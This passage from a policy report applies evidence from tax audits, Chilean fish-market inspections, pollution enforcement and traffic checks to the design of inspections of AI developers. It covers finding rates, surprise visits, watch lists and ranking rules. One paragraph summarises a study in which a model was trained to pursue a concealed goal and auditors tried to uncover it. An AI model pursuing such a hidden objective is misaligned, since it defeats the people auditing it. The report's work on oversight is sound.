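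Like Feinstein's method, this one misses violations that no inspector could find. Suppose there are another 20 violations that neither team could find because the evidence is in messages neither was allowed to read. Team A's true finding rate is then 12 out of 40, or 30%, but the two teams' lists are the same as they would be without those 20. The estimate is also too high if the teams talk to each other or both start with the most obvious places. The regulator should give them different starting points, such as documents for one team and interviews for the other, and treat the estimated rate as an upper limit.

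Planting violations avoids some of these problems because the regulator knows which violations were planted. With the developer's agreement, a separate unit could alter the inspectors' copy of the records by deleting a failed test, changing a date or substituting a different version of the model. Inspectors would know that this sometimes happens but not where, and the unit would tell them which violations were planted before anyone accused the developer. If inspectors found 26 of 40 planted violations, they would be finding about 65% of violations of that kind, with a plausible range of 48% to 79%. Real violators may hide violations better than the regulator's staff do, so the planted cases should include some that are very hard to find.

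In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a fault in an AI model by training it to pursue a concealed goal, then asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. Four teams are too few to estimate how often auditors would find such a fault, but the result agrees with the tax evidence that access can matter more than effort.

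Regulators can also check inspections against violations that come to light later. Whenever an employee, an accident or the developer itself reveals an old violation, the regulator should look up whether an inspection covered that period and missed it. Guyton and colleagues learned about the 187 account holders this way. The check can reveal kinds of violation that no inspector had thought to look for, though it may take years to produce enough cases.

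Once the regulator has estimated d, it can correct its other figures. If inspectors find rule-breaking in 5% of the decisions they sample and their finding rate is 60%, the true rate is about 8.3%. The regulator can also judge whether repeating inspections is a good use of its capacity. Suppose it can do ten inspections a year for 30 developers and finds 40% of the violations at each developer it inspects, so it detects about 13% of all violations. If it uses two of the ten to repeat earlier inspections, and what it learns raises the finding rate to 60%, it detects 16% while inspecting only eight developers.

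## Announcing inspections and following them up

An inspectorate's finding rate can change because developers react to inspections. A warning may lead a developer to correct a violation before the inspectors arrive, or to hide it better. After the visit, the developer knows more about what inspectors look for and what they overlook. Tax researchers have tested warnings in randomised experiments, and some have followed audited taxpayers for more than a decade.

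### Warning letters in Minnesota

In January 1995, the Minnesota Department of Revenue told 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers by letter that it would examine their next state and federal returns, and that it might also review earlier years if it found irregularities. The department's report, *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996), compared these taxpayers with similar ones who got no letter.

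Among people with incomes up to $100,000, the letter raised reported income by an average of $1,131 and state tax by $87, or about 6%. The sample overrepresented business owners. When Coleman adjusted for this, the rise in tax fell to $41 and was no longer statistically significant, although a more sensitive measure, the balance due at filing, still showed a clear increase. People who had business or farm income and paid tax in instalments during the year paid $186 more. Everyone else in this income range paid only $36 more, probably because most had little income they could hide.

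The letter did not have this effect on people with incomes above $100,000. In *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 2001), the tax they reported fell sharply relative to the control group. Coleman more cautiously describes a mixed reaction with little net effect. The average drop was $288, but its standard error was almost $2,500 because high incomes vary so much from year to year. A test that gives little weight to extreme values did find a decline. With only 582 people in this comparison, it is fairly clear that the warning didn't produce the usual increase, but much less clear that it made rich taxpayers report less.

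In an earlier paper, *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (1998), the same three economists suggest that these taxpayers saw the audit as a negotiation. For example, an adviser might think the law could support a tax bill of anywhere from $80,000 to $120,000. The client might normally report $100,000 to avoid attracting an audit. Once an audit is certain, the higher figure no longer helps, so the client might report $80,000 as an opening bid, leaving room for concessions. An employee with one salary has no such range to negotiate over.

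AI developers resemble Minnesota's high-income group more than its average taxpayer. They are a handful of sophisticated companies that employ lawyers, and many of their duties depend on judgements, such as whether a risk assessment was adequate. A developer that expects an inspection might submit the narrowest defensible list of its models and the shortest account of its tests, and disclose the rest only when inspectors ask.

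### A threat with and without a number

Most firms in Uruguay seem to have responded to the mention of an audit rather than to its probability. *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, by Bergolo and colleagues, studied letters that the country's tax authority sent to more than 20,000 firms. Letters that mentioned audits raised tax payments by about 6%. Firms received different figures for the probability of an audit, all truthful, but those given a higher figure paid no more than those given a lower one.

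If the letters worked by deterrence, a higher audit probability should always make them more effective. They may instead have worked as reminders to managers who had not been thinking about audits. The Danish letters had a larger effect when they announced a certain audit than when they gave a 50% chance, but recipients could hardly miss the difference between 50% and certainty.

A regulator may therefore get some deterrence cheaply by reminding every developer that it inspects. But the effect depends on developers overestimating their chance of detection, which experience can correct. In the €200 million example, a developer that puts its chance of detection at 35% complies, even if the true chance is 10%. If it and its competitors hear of hardly any findings for a few years, it will lower its estimate. A large AI developer would probably work out the real odds faster than Uruguay's firms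 did, since those firms paid only about $10,000 each in tax on average.

### Fish vendors who learned the inspectors' routine

Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, every September while it reproduces. In 2015 the national fisheries agency sent inspectors to outdoor markets, where they could confiscate hake and fine the vendor $200, about two weeks' earnings. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, randomly assigned 83 of 106 groups of vendors to these inspections. Inspectors visited some groups on a fixed weekly schedule and others on changing days. The researchers separately varied whether inspectors came once or twice a week. They also sent people posing as shoppers to try to buy hake.

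Unpredictable visits reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points relative to the control group. Predictable visits reduced it by 6 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Vendors moved between markets in groups during the week and kept selling in the markets that inspectors didn't visit.

Vendors also adapted to the search itself. Some hid hake in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and said it had been caught legally in August, an excuse that inspectors often accepted. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the inspected stalls that still sold hake were doing one or the other. The shoppers saw neither practice outside the inspected areas once inspections had begun.

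A simple version of the researchers' model shows why extra visits can fail. A vendor gains g from selling hake and pays a fine F if caught. The vendor estimates the chance of a visit at q. Hiding the fish costs K and defeats a visit with probability h, so the vendor compares two expected profits:

Selling openly: g − q × F

Selling from a hiding place: g − q × (1 − h) × F − K

Each visit raises the vendor's estimate of q, the chance of a visit, which discourages selling. But it also teaches the vendor where inspectors look, which raises h, the chance that hiding the fish works. Suppose a day's hake brings a profit of $30, the vendor expects a visit half the time, and hiding the fish costs $5. Selling openly loses $70 on average, so a vendor who doesn't know how to hide fish stops. Once hiding works 80% of the time, selling hidden fish earns $5 on average, and the vendor starts again.

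The evidence on frequency is weaker than the evidence on predictability. One visit a week cut sales by 16 points and two visits by 7, but chance could explain the difference. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak nevertheless write that more frequent monitoring "backfired". The experiment also lasted only a month, and in their model frequent visits deter better again once vendors have learned all they can about hiding.

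AI developers have fewer inspections to learn from, but they can write down every question an inspector asks, and firms that share a law firm may learn from each other's inspections. The nearest equivalent to claiming that fish is frozen is claiming an exemption that inspectors accept without checking. If developers begin to call far more of their models "research prototypes" after inspections start, inspectors should examine several of those models.

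### What taxpayers do after an audit

Audits of suspicious taxpayers can look more effective than they are. People often attract an audit because of one unusual year, and their next return would look more normal anyway. In *Compliance effects of risk-based tax audits*, Løyland, Raaum and colleagues (2019) followed Norwegian taxpayers who had claimed large deductions but were not in the random audit sample. Their self-reported deductions fell from an average of 49,091 kroner to 29,615 within two years. A researcher who compared audited people only with their own earlier returns would have credited much of that fall to the audit.

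Random audits avoid this problem. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) used them to follow Americans for 14 years after an in-person audit. The extra tax people paid in those years was worth 3.2 times what the audit itself had raised. Including this later tax, a dollar spent on auditing people above the 90th income percentile brings in more than $12, compared with about $5 for people in the bottom half.

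An earlier study of the same audit programme found no lasting improvement among the top fifth of earners. Boning and colleagues attribute that result to the study not adjusting for the tendency of very high incomes to fall afterwards. Their own estimate for the top 1% is imprecise, so the evidence is weakest for the taxpayers most like AI developers.

Advani, Elming and Shaw, in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (2023), found that British taxpayers also reported more tax for five years after a random audit, and that this later increase accounted for 60% to 65% of the revenue from audits. Only people whose returns had contained errors reported more. The effect lasted longer for stable kinds of income, which suggests that the audit gave the authority information that made later misreporting harder. For example, a pensioner would struggle to explain a sharp drop in reported pension income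 after an audit, while a freelancer could say that business was bad.

*Detection Without Deterrence*, by Best, Shah and Waseem, reports a very different result from a national programme of random value-added tax audits in Pakistan. Auditors uncovered substantial evasion, but the firms did not become more compliant afterwards. Finding a violation evidently isn't enough to prevent the next one, because the firm also has to expect consequences if it violates again.

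### Letters and visits

The type of audit may matter too. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) compared about 17,000 self-employed Americans whom the IRS audited for tax year 2014 with 360,000 it did not audit, weighting the two groups to match on more than 200 characteristics, including the IRS's own risk scores. The table shows how reported tax changed after the audit, relative to similar people the IRS had not audited.

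| Type of audit | Began before the next year's return | Began after the next year's return |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Up 42% over two years | Up 21% |
| By letter | Down 3% in the first year and 6% in the second | Up 26% in the first year |

Visits raised reported tax no matter when they began. Letters lowered it slightly when they came early and raised it when they came late. The pattern was similar for earlier tax years, but Beer and colleagues couldn't explain it. Differences in the issues the letters covered didn't account for it, and neither did letters being impersonal, since late letters worked well. The IRS had chosen whom to audit, so the groups may also have differed in ways the study didn't measure.

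Norway's experience suggests that letters can have a lasting effect. In 2013 the tax administration randomly selected 15,000 taxpayers from about 310,000 who had claimed certain large deductions, and audited them from the office. It corrected about a fifth of their returns. Over the next two years, the audited group's self-reported deductions were more than 2,000 kroner a year lower, and the difference stayed above 1,000 kroner for another two. Løyland and colleagues calculate that these later changes brought in more tax than the audits recovered directly. The effect was larger for taxpayers with high risk scores.

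Most of the Norwegians whose returns needed no correction never knew about the audit, so the improvement must have come mainly from people whose claims the authority rejected. This agrees with the British finding that only people with errors changed their behaviour. An AI regulator should therefore expect a letter to change behaviour mainly when it leads to a specific correction.

### Why some people comply less afterwards

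In some laboratory games, volunteers cheat more just after an audit. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who shelter in a fresh crater because they believe a second shell won't land in the same place. When each audit is drawn independently at random, a recent audit doesn't make another one less likely. But if an inspectorate always inspects every developer on its list before returning to any of them, a developer that has just been inspected is right to expect no further inspection until the others have had theirs.

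An audit can also show a taxpayer how little auditors find. *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance* reports a laboratory experiment in which Kasper and Alm varied the share of undeclared income that an audit uncovered. Effective audits made participants more honest afterwards, and ineffective ones made them less so.

A developer could reach the same conclusion. Suppose it starts by expecting a 50% chance of inspection and a 60% chance that inspectors would find a violation, so it puts the chance of detection at 30%. If inspectors then visit and miss a serious violation, the developer might raise its first estimate to 70% but cut the second to 20%. Its estimated chance of detection would fall to 14%, making another violation more attractive.

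Other taxpayers may try to win back the money the audit cost them. Some may not take the audit seriously. Beer and colleagues cite an American survey in which most people the IRS had audited by letter said they had not had an audit.

### The effect on those who were not inspected

Economists find general deterrence harder to measure than the effect on audited people, because everyone learns something about audits. *The Comprehensive General Indirect Effect of Auditing Individual Income Tax Returns*, a 2025 IRS working paper by Plumley, Rodriguez and colleagues, uses random audits of returns for tax years 2006 to 2015. For each type of taxpayer, they compared misreporting with the audit rate three years earlier, since news of audits takes time to spread. They estimate that a dollar spent on audits brings in about $3 directly and another $5 to $20 from the general population.

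Three earlier studies estimated this indirect revenue at six, nine and eleven times the direct revenue. A fourth, which covered only high-income taxpayers, estimated it at twice the direct revenue, and two others found mixed results. Most of these studies compared places or periods with different audit rates, which is hard to interpret because authorities may send auditors where evasion is already high. The three-year delay reduces this problem, because people's behaviour today can't have caused the audits of three years ago.

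Plumley and colleagues did not adjust for other changes that affected everyone in a given year. Audit rates fell for most types of taxpayer after 2008, so if the financial crisis or a change in the economy made people less honest during the same period, they could have attributed this to the fall in audits. They also count an audit by letter the same as a long visit, and measure only the misreporting that auditors detected. The estimates come from a draft, and the top of the range is four times the bottom.

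The paper also reports signs that evasion shifted to deductions and credits. When the audit rate rose by one percentage point, misreporting of partnership income and capital gains fell by about $450 per return with such income, while overclaimed deductions and credits each rose by about $95 per return. A one-point rise would have more than doubled the audit rate in any of these years.

For large companies, the most relevant result that Plumley and colleagues cite comes from a 2012 study by Hoopes, Mescall and Pittman, which found that doubling the audit rate raised companies' effective tax rates by 7%. Many corporate tax executives also said they kept track of past audit rates. Other studies found that when the IRS visits or audits one client of a tax preparer, the preparer's other clients become more compliant. Law firms and outside evaluators that work for several AI developers could spread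 news of inspections in the same way.

None of these ratios gives an estimate for AI. The IRS audits fewer than one individual in a hundred, so even a tiny change in what the rest pay adds up to a lot of money. An inspectorate that closely inspects ten of 30 developers a year will reach most of them within a few years, so the effect on the inspected developers themselves will matter more than it does in tax.

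### Following up the EU's information requests

The AI Office's requests of August 2026 resemble audits by letter, since they ask for documents rather than letting inspectors search for them. Beer and colleagues report that American taxpayers ignore 40% of the IRS's audit letters. A developer is unlikely to risk a fine by ignoring a request. A greater danger is that it sends 300 pages, hears nothing more and concludes that nobody read them.

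The Office could avoid this by replying to every developer within, say, 90 days with at least one specific question about its answer. If a specialist needs two weeks to read each answer and write the questions, 30 developers would take 60 weeks of work. The Office could then choose a few answers by lottery and compare them with original records. It should penalize any false statement it finds this way, since the Pakistani audits show that a finding may achieve little on its own.

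The Office can't use the American results to decide when to send its letters. The early letters that backfired arrived before taxpayers filed their next return, but developers have no equivalent annual date, and nobody knows why the timing mattered.

### What to publish and what to keep unpredictable

A regulator has to tell developers what the rules require, but it doesn't have to tell them how it will search for violations. The table suggests which information to disclose and which to withhold.

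| Subject | Publish | Keep unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | How many inspections come from the lottery and how many from risk scores | Which developers come next |
| Timing | How quickly a developer must provide access | The date of the visit |
| Method | The standards, and the records developers must keep | Which models, decisions and employees inspectors will examine |
| Results | Violations, penalties and the time taken to correct them | Where inspectors looked without success |

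The regulator should publish its true inspection rate every year. The Uruguayan letters suggest that overstating the rate would add little deterrence, and in an industry of 30 companies, developers would soon discover the exaggeration. If the true rate is lower than developers believe, publishing it may weaken deterrence for a while. But developers will discover a low rate anyway, and the inspectorate can also use the published figure to argue for more staff. The IRS releases total audit numbers about two years late and detailed rates about five years late. An AI regulator would have so few cases that it could publish its figures within months.

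Annual reminders could go to all developers at once. The IRS issues unusually many press releases about enforcement in the weeks before the filing deadline, but Slemrod notes that nobody has shown whether news in April affects taxpayers more than news in November. The content of the reminders may matter. Minnesota also sent 20,000 people a letter saying that most taxpayers report correctly and that a small number of deliberate cheats owe most of the unpaid tax. That letter had a modest positive effect, while a letter about the public services that taxes pay for had none. If random samples show that developers handle 95% of safety decisions properly, the regulator should say so when it lists violations.

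Published findings also reach customers, who can put pressure on companies. In Chile, a campaign of letters, flyers and posters asked consumers not to buy hake in September. It reduced sales by about 13 percentage points, close to the effect of inspections, and vendors in areas with only the campaign didn't start hiding or freezing their fish. Fooling inspectors does little to help a vendor whose customers no longer want the product. AI customers would need the regulator's findings in a form they could use when choosing a supplier.

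The regulator should give only short notice of a particular inspection. It can first order the developer to preserve its records and hand over a copy of its logs, then give the date only a day or two before the visit. Short notice means inspectors have to keep more days free, as the Chilean officials did. Some visits also need preparation, such as security clearance for a data centre, but the regulator can arrange that for every developer at the start of the year.

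To discourage developers from treating their first answer as an opening bid, the regulator could reduce the fine for any omission a developer reports before it learns of the inspection, and charge the full fine once an inspector has found the omission. The first written answer would then matter even if the developer later agreed to correct it. Some Minnesotans did correct themselves early. In one group of business owners with large deductions, those who got the letter paid an average of $338 more before they filed, which could reduce a later penalty. Coleman found this group by searching the data for strong responses, so the figure is probably too high for business owners in general.

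### When to return

A developer should never be able to work out that it won't be inspected in the next year. With ten close inspections a year for 30 developers, the average chance of an inspection is about 2.8% a month. If a recent inspection doesn't change that chance, a developer inspected in January has about a 27% chance of another inspection before the end of the year. Under a rule that nobody gets a second inspection until everyone has had a first, that chance would be zero.

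When inspectors find a violation, they need to check that the developer has corrected it. They can set a deadline and then return on a random day in the following three months. Otherwise, a developer might restore a missing safety test for the deadline and drop it a week later. The return visit can be brief because the inspectors already know what to look for.

The British results suggest that information from an inspection stays useful until the facts change. A list of a developer's data centres and the people who can approve a release might be useful for years, but test results for one model may be out of date after its next update. Inspectors could therefore ask for short written updates on whatever changes quickly, and visit only for matters that those updates can't settle.

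### How to avoid teaching developers the gaps

Inspectors have to tell the developer which rule it broke and what evidence supports the finding, so that it can correct the violation and defend itself. The developer doesn't have the same need to know which searches found nothing. The final report can list the violations found and the rules the inspection covered, without declaring that everything else was in order.

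Inspectors' questions also reveal what they are interested in. If they ask only for the logs of cyberattack tests, the developer learns that they aren't examining its tests for biological risks this time. Asking for both sets of logs and studying one in depth would reveal less. This creates some extra work for the developer, so inspectors should do it with records that are easy to copy and not with long interviews. Changing some of the topics and team members between visits also makes it harder for the developer to predict the next inspection from the last.

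A gap in what inspectors check can be less useful to a developer if inspectors might discover it later. An employee or another case may reveal that the developer discusses awkward decisions in a messaging system that inspectors have never asked about. If inspectors can then read old messages and penalise old violations, the developer can still be punished after passing an inspection. Any duty to keep test records should therefore cover such messages too.

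A regulator can test whether its inspections improve later behaviour by comparing developers chosen for inspection by lottery with those it didn't inspect. Including developers inspected because of a scandal would bias the comparison, since many would have fewer violations the next year anyway. The regulator can measure violations using the annual samples of 50 decisions from each developer, but three lottery inspections a year give only 150 decisions from inspected companies. If the usual violation rate is 5%, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be nearly four percentage points. After five years it would fall to about 1.6 points, or somewhat more than that if violations cluster within companies.

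## Dividing a small inspectorate's time

How many developers a small inspectorate can deter depends heavily on how it divides its time. The example below uses invented but plausible figures.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Staff | 20 inspectors with 40 working weeks each, or 800 inspector-weeks a year |
| Close inspection of one developer | 60 inspector-weeks, so 13 inspections a year |
| Developers | 30, of which six are much larger than the rest |
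| Finding rate (d) | 50% |
| Detection probability needed for deterrence | 25% |

Twenty inspectors is about half the staff of the AI Office's safety unit, and 60 weeks is roughly twice the work METR put into its assessment of Anthropic. The 25% comes from the €200 million example, in which a developer expects to pay the EU's maximum fine and give back its gain. Smaller developers face smaller fines, but the example assumes their gains are smaller in the same proportion.

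If the inspectorate draws 13 of the 30 developers in an equal lottery, each has a 43% chance of inspection and a 22% chance of detection. The detection chance is below the 25% needed to make the violation unprofitable, so the lottery deters none of them. It would deter slightly less profitable violations, worth up to about €166 million to the large developer instead of €200 million.

Suppose the inspectorate instead inspects the six largest developers every year. Each then has a 50% chance of being caught if it breaks the rule, so all six comply. The seven remaining inspections give each of the 24 smaller developers a 29% chance of being inspected and a 15% chance of being caught, so all 24 still gain by breaking the rule.

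But the six largest developers now face twice the risk that deterrence requires. A 50% chance of inspection would be enough, since half of that is 25%. One inspection a year can therefore deter two developers, and 13 can deter 26. The inspectorate would publish a list of 26 developers and inspect 13 of them, chosen by lottery, but the four developers left off the list would know that they would not be inspected.

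### Which assumption matters most

Under an equal lottery, the detection probability is:

W / (w × N) × d

W is the number of inspector-weeks available, w is the number each inspection takes, and N is the number of developers. The table changes one assumption at a time. Its last column shows the largest number of developers the inspectorate could deter if it left some out of the lottery.

| Change | Inspections a year | Detection in an equal lottery | Detection needed | Most developers deterred |
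|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 22% | 25% | 26 |
| Finding rate 60% | 13 | 26% | 25% | 30 |
| Finding rate 30% | 13 | 13% | 25% | 15 |
| Finding rate 20% | 13 | 9% | 25% | 0 |
| Expected fine doubled | 13 | 22% | 14% | 30 |
| Expected fine halved | 13 | 22% | 40% | 16 |
| Expected fine one tenth | 13 | 22% | 77% | 0 |
| Inspection takes 48 weeks | 16 | 27% | 25% | 30 |
| Inspection takes 120 weeks | 6 | 10% | 25% | 12 |

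The equal lottery falls just short, so a small improvement can fix it. Three more inspectors would be enough, since 23 people can carry out 15 inspections a year. Raising the finding rate by a fifth or shortening inspections by a fifth would also work. Raising the fine by a fifth narrowly fails, because the fine is only part of what a violator loses.

The finding rate matters most because it limits what the other changes can achieve. If it is 20%, even visiting every developer every year would fall short of the required 25% detection rate. A low expected fine is just as damaging, because if developers expect to pay a tenth of the maximum, no division of the inspectors' time deters anyone. If a developer can keep its gain, as the EU's AI Act now allows, the required detection rate rises to 33% and the inspectorate can deter at most 19 developers.

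Shorter inspections are worthwhile only if they still find enough violations. Halving their length to 30 weeks allows 26 a year, and an equal lottery then deters everyone as long as each inspection finds at least 29% of violations. Halving the length without measuring that percentage is a large risk.

### Concentrating inspections on part of the industry

The list of 26 is an example of concentrated enforcement. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses the policing of speeding drivers to analyse school exams. If pupils find learning hard and an exam can cover only part of a subject, they may not study at all, because any one question is unlikely to appear. Lazear concludes that incentives should be concentrated where acting takes a lot of effort, so these pupils should be told exactly what the exam will cover.

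*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) gives an example with 100 citizens. Half would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone has a 50% chance of being checked, and all 50 potential criminals offend. If the police instead announce that they will check every brown-eyed person, and half of each group has brown eyes, only the 25 potential criminals with blue eyes offend. The same number of checks halves crime, even though eye colour is unrelated to honesty.

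In their general model, people differ in how much they gain from crime. Concentrating checks on some people helps when the first few checks deter hardly anyone and later ones deter many. If the first few checks deter most people, the police should check everyone equally. Dividing people into more than two groups never improves the result.

Concentrating inspections works unusually well in the AI example because every developer needs the same 25% probability of detection to comply. The inspectorate can provide an average of 21.7%, which is 87% of that, so it can deter 87% of the developers, or 26, by concentrating its inspections on them. Real developers have different thresholds. If some would comply at 10% and others only at 40%, an equal lottery would already deter part of the industry, and concentration would add less.

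The evidence for concentration comes from highways in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders. From 2000 to 2003, the police announced six-hour periods in which they would use radar on a particular stretch of road, but not the direction of traffic or the exact spot. On the two main highways, an announcement raised a driver's estimated chance of a check from 1–2% to 20–24%. Eeckhout and colleagues estimate that speeding fell by 5% to 19% on these roads and by 2% to 9% on a third road. That is a modest response to a more than tenfold increase in risk, though some drivers may not have heard the announcements. AI companies would be very unlikely to miss their names on a list of inspection targets.

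The police budget for speeding tickets more than doubled between 2000 and 2002. The police then announced checks about five times as often but kept the chance of a check during each announced period about the same, as the model recommends. An AI inspectorate that gets more staff should likewise add developers to its list before it visits each one more often.

Concentrating inspections depends on developers believing the announcement. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models audits of whether AI companies have removed the influence of personal data from their models after a deletion request. In the paper's model, the regulator gets better value from its audits by disclosing its inspection policy in advance and committing to it than by keeping the policy secret. This result concerns inspection rates, so it doesn't conflict with keeping the date and subject of each visit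 secret.

People must also be unable to leave the group that the authority is watching. In the Indian state of Rajasthan, drunk drivers took other routes to avoid police checkpoints. When the police randomly varied the place and frequency of their checks, avoiding them became harder, and night-time accidents fell by 17% and deaths by 25%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Drunk Drivers*. A listed AI developer could similarly move risky work to a partner that isn't on the list. The inspectorate should therefore treat companies that share models or owners as one developer.

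Publishing a list also breaks the rule that no developer should be able to rule out an inspection next year. The inspectorate can keep that rule and deter only one developer fewer, still with 13 inspections, by giving 25 developers a 50% chance of inspection and the other five a 10% chance. It can redraw the two groups each year for fairness, as the Belgian police rotated their announcements among roads. But a developer might then delay its violations until a year when it is in the 10% group, unless inspectors can later examine that year's records.

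Concentrating inspections can also waste them on a developer that is too important to punish. If hospitals and ministries depend on one company's model, that company may expect to be fined at most a tenth of the maximum. Deterring it would then require a 77% chance of detection, and even annual inspections provide only 50%. Garvie and Keeler found, in a theoretical model of pollution control, that a regulator with limited powers usually spends more on firms with higher compliance costs. Spending more on a firm would be a mistake if no feasible amount of inspection could change its behavior. The inspectorate might still need to inspect such a company to find dangers, but it shouldn't count those visits as deterrence.

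The case for frequent inspections is stronger when the expected fine is low but not negligible. If the chance of detection is 50%, a developer still complies when it expects to give back its gain and pay only a third of the maximum fine. Inspecting the six largest developers every year therefore allows for some leniency by the regulator or the courts.

### Inspecting more often after a violation

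An inspectorate can also base how often it visits developers on their compliance records. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington used this idea to explain why companies often obey environmental rules even though inspections are rare and fines are small. In his model, a regulator keeps some firms on a watch list, inspecting them more often and fining them more for violations. Other firms are added to the list if they are caught breaking the rules. A firm on the list has a chance of being removed when an inspection finds that it complies.

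*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) gives an example of this. Complying costs a firm 200 in each period. In the ordinary group, the chance of inspection is 20% and the fine is 50. On the watch list, the chance is 50% and the fine is 300, so the expected fine is 150. Even on the watch list, a firm that thinks only about the current period would rather risk the fine than spend 200.

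But a firm on the watch list has a 45% chance of returning to the ordinary group if it complies, because inspectors visit half the time and release 90% of the firms they find compliant. If the firm values money in the next period at 90% of money now, returning to the ordinary group is worth about 250. A 45% chance of that is worth about 112, which is more than the 50 by which the cost of complying exceeds the expected fine, so the firm complies. Economists call this extra incentive enforcement leverage.

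The rule has an awkward side effect. Firms in the ordinary group still break the rules, and those on the watch list comply only until they get off it. With an inspection probability of p₁ in the ordinary group and p₂ on the watch list, and a chance u of release after a clean inspection, such a firm spends this share of its time in the ordinary group:

p₂u / (p₁ + p₂u)

With the figures above, the share is 0.45 / 0.65, or 69%, so the rule gets firms to comply 31% of the time.

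Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 students. In the case just described, the model predicted that students would always violate in the ordinary group and never on the watch list. They violated 89% of the time in the ordinary group and 37% of the time on the watch list. When the chance of release after a clean inspection was only 10%, violations on the watch list rose to 49%, although the model predicted 100%. The students responded to the incentives in the predicted direction, but much less sharply. A regulator should therefore not design a rule that works only if every company reacts exactly at the threshold.

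The best field evidence comes from American air pollution control. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) puts serious or repeat offenders in a category called high priority violators, which brings more inspections and higher fines. In a 2019 draft, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer describe a Texas oil refinery that entered this category in 2011 after a closed valve caused a leak. A year later it had a minor release like its earlier ones, but the fine was twice as high. The refinery left the category in 2013, after making two investments in pollution control.

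In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) used the records of such plants to estimate what inspections, fines and new equipment cost them, then simulated other enforcement rules. In their simulations, removing escalation raised pollution damage by 164% if total fines stayed the same, and keeping damage at the same level required 519% more in fines. These results come from a model of how plants make decisions, not an experiment, but the model draws on seven years of data on most of the country's heavily polluting industrial plants.

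Escalation reduces the need for fines because the threat of one can be enough to make a firm comply. In an appendix, Blundell and colleagues describe a plant that has one violation and may soon have another. A regulator that fines every violation punishes the plant before it has had time to install new equipment. If the regulator fines only plants that fail to invest after a warning, it gets the same investment and, in their simplest case, collects no fines. This is valuable when fines are expensive to impose, as they would be if fining an AI developer required a long court case.

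Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that Harrington's result may not hold when firms differ and the regulator doesn't know their compliance costs, as would be the case for an AI inspectorate. *Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation for compliance despite weak enforcement, in which the agency tolerates some violations in exchange for more compliance elsewhere. If that is right, a regulator that began to punish every minor violation could lose that additional compliance.

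A watch list helps only a little with the 24 smaller developers. Suppose that each year the inspectorate has a 10% chance of visiting an ordinary developer and a 46% chance of visiting a listed one, and that a clean inspection gives a listed developer a 10% chance of release. This takes about seven inspections a year. In the long run, 12 or 13 developers are on the list and comply, compared with 11 if the inspectorate chooses a fixed list by lottery and keeps the same 10% minimum for the rest. Listed developers comply at a 46% chance of inspection, rather than the 50% otherwise needed, because they also want to get off the list.

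The larger problem is that the watch list grows slowly. If all 24 firms start in the ordinary group, the inspectorate catches about one violator a year, and the list takes about seven years to reach half its final size. A rule that Lana Friesen proposed in 2003 avoids this delay because firms enter the watch list by lottery. They leave it by showing that they comply. According to Cason and Gangadharan, Friesen's rule needed slightly fewer inspections than Harrington's in a laboratory comparison.

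A watch list also works only if the regulator carries out its threat. The EPA deals with so many plants that escalating against one is routine. For a regulator with 30 developers, each escalation would be a public fight with a company whose cooperation it may need next month. The regulator might excuse a serious violation as a misunderstanding, and the other developers would notice. A published rule that automatically adds a developer to the list after certain findings would make violations harder to excuse.

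Automatic rules are also risky because inspectors sometimes accuse a company wrongly. Cason and Gangadharan note that adding a third group for habitual offenders, which firms can never leave, can reduce violations dramatically. But if even a few accusations are mistaken, every firm eventually ends up in that group and the regulator has to inspect all of them all the time. Many findings about AI safety are matters of judgement, so developers on a watch list need a right to appeal and a way to leave.

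The inspectorate should also check the past records of any developer it puts on the watch list. James Alm and colleagues tested two tax audit rules in the laboratory in 1993. When an audit that found cheating led to audits of future returns, participants could cheat until they were caught and then report honestly for two rounds. When it led to audits of past returns, that strategy didn't work, and participants complied more. Environmental regulators often can't use this second rule because they can't go back and measure past emissions, but an AI inspectorate can use it if developers have to keep their test records.

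### Ranking developers against each other

Under a ranking rule, the inspectorate compares developers on some outside measure and inspects those that look worst. Scott Gilpatric, Christian Vossler and Michael McKee proposed such a rule in 2011 and tested it in the laboratory, where it produced more honest reporting than random audits did. The rule works because companies compete to avoid inspection. A violation makes a company look worse than its peers, which raises its chance of being inspected.

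Suppose the ranking is accurate and the inspectorate has seven inspections for the 24 smaller developers. If only one developer breaks the rules, it ranks last and is certain to be inspected, which gives it a 50% chance of detection. If 14 break the rules, each has a 50% chance of inspection and a 25% chance of detection, which is just enough to deter them. If 15 or more break the rules, each one's chance of detection falls below 25%, which is too low to deter them.

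The same rule can therefore lead to all 24 complying or all 24 cheating. If all comply, none wants to start cheating. If all cheat, they look equally bad, so each has a 15% chance of detection and none wants to be the first to stop. Das and colleagues judge audit policies by the worst outcome for the authority, and a regulator should judge a ranking rule the same way.

Collusion makes the bad outcome more likely. Participants in laboratory experiments are usually strangers, while AI developers share trade associations, law firms and former employees. Even without a secret agreement, if an industry standard leaves out an expensive safety test, every developer can skip it and keep its place in the ranking. The inspectorate should therefore also compare developers with a fixed standard, so that it notices when the whole industry does badly.

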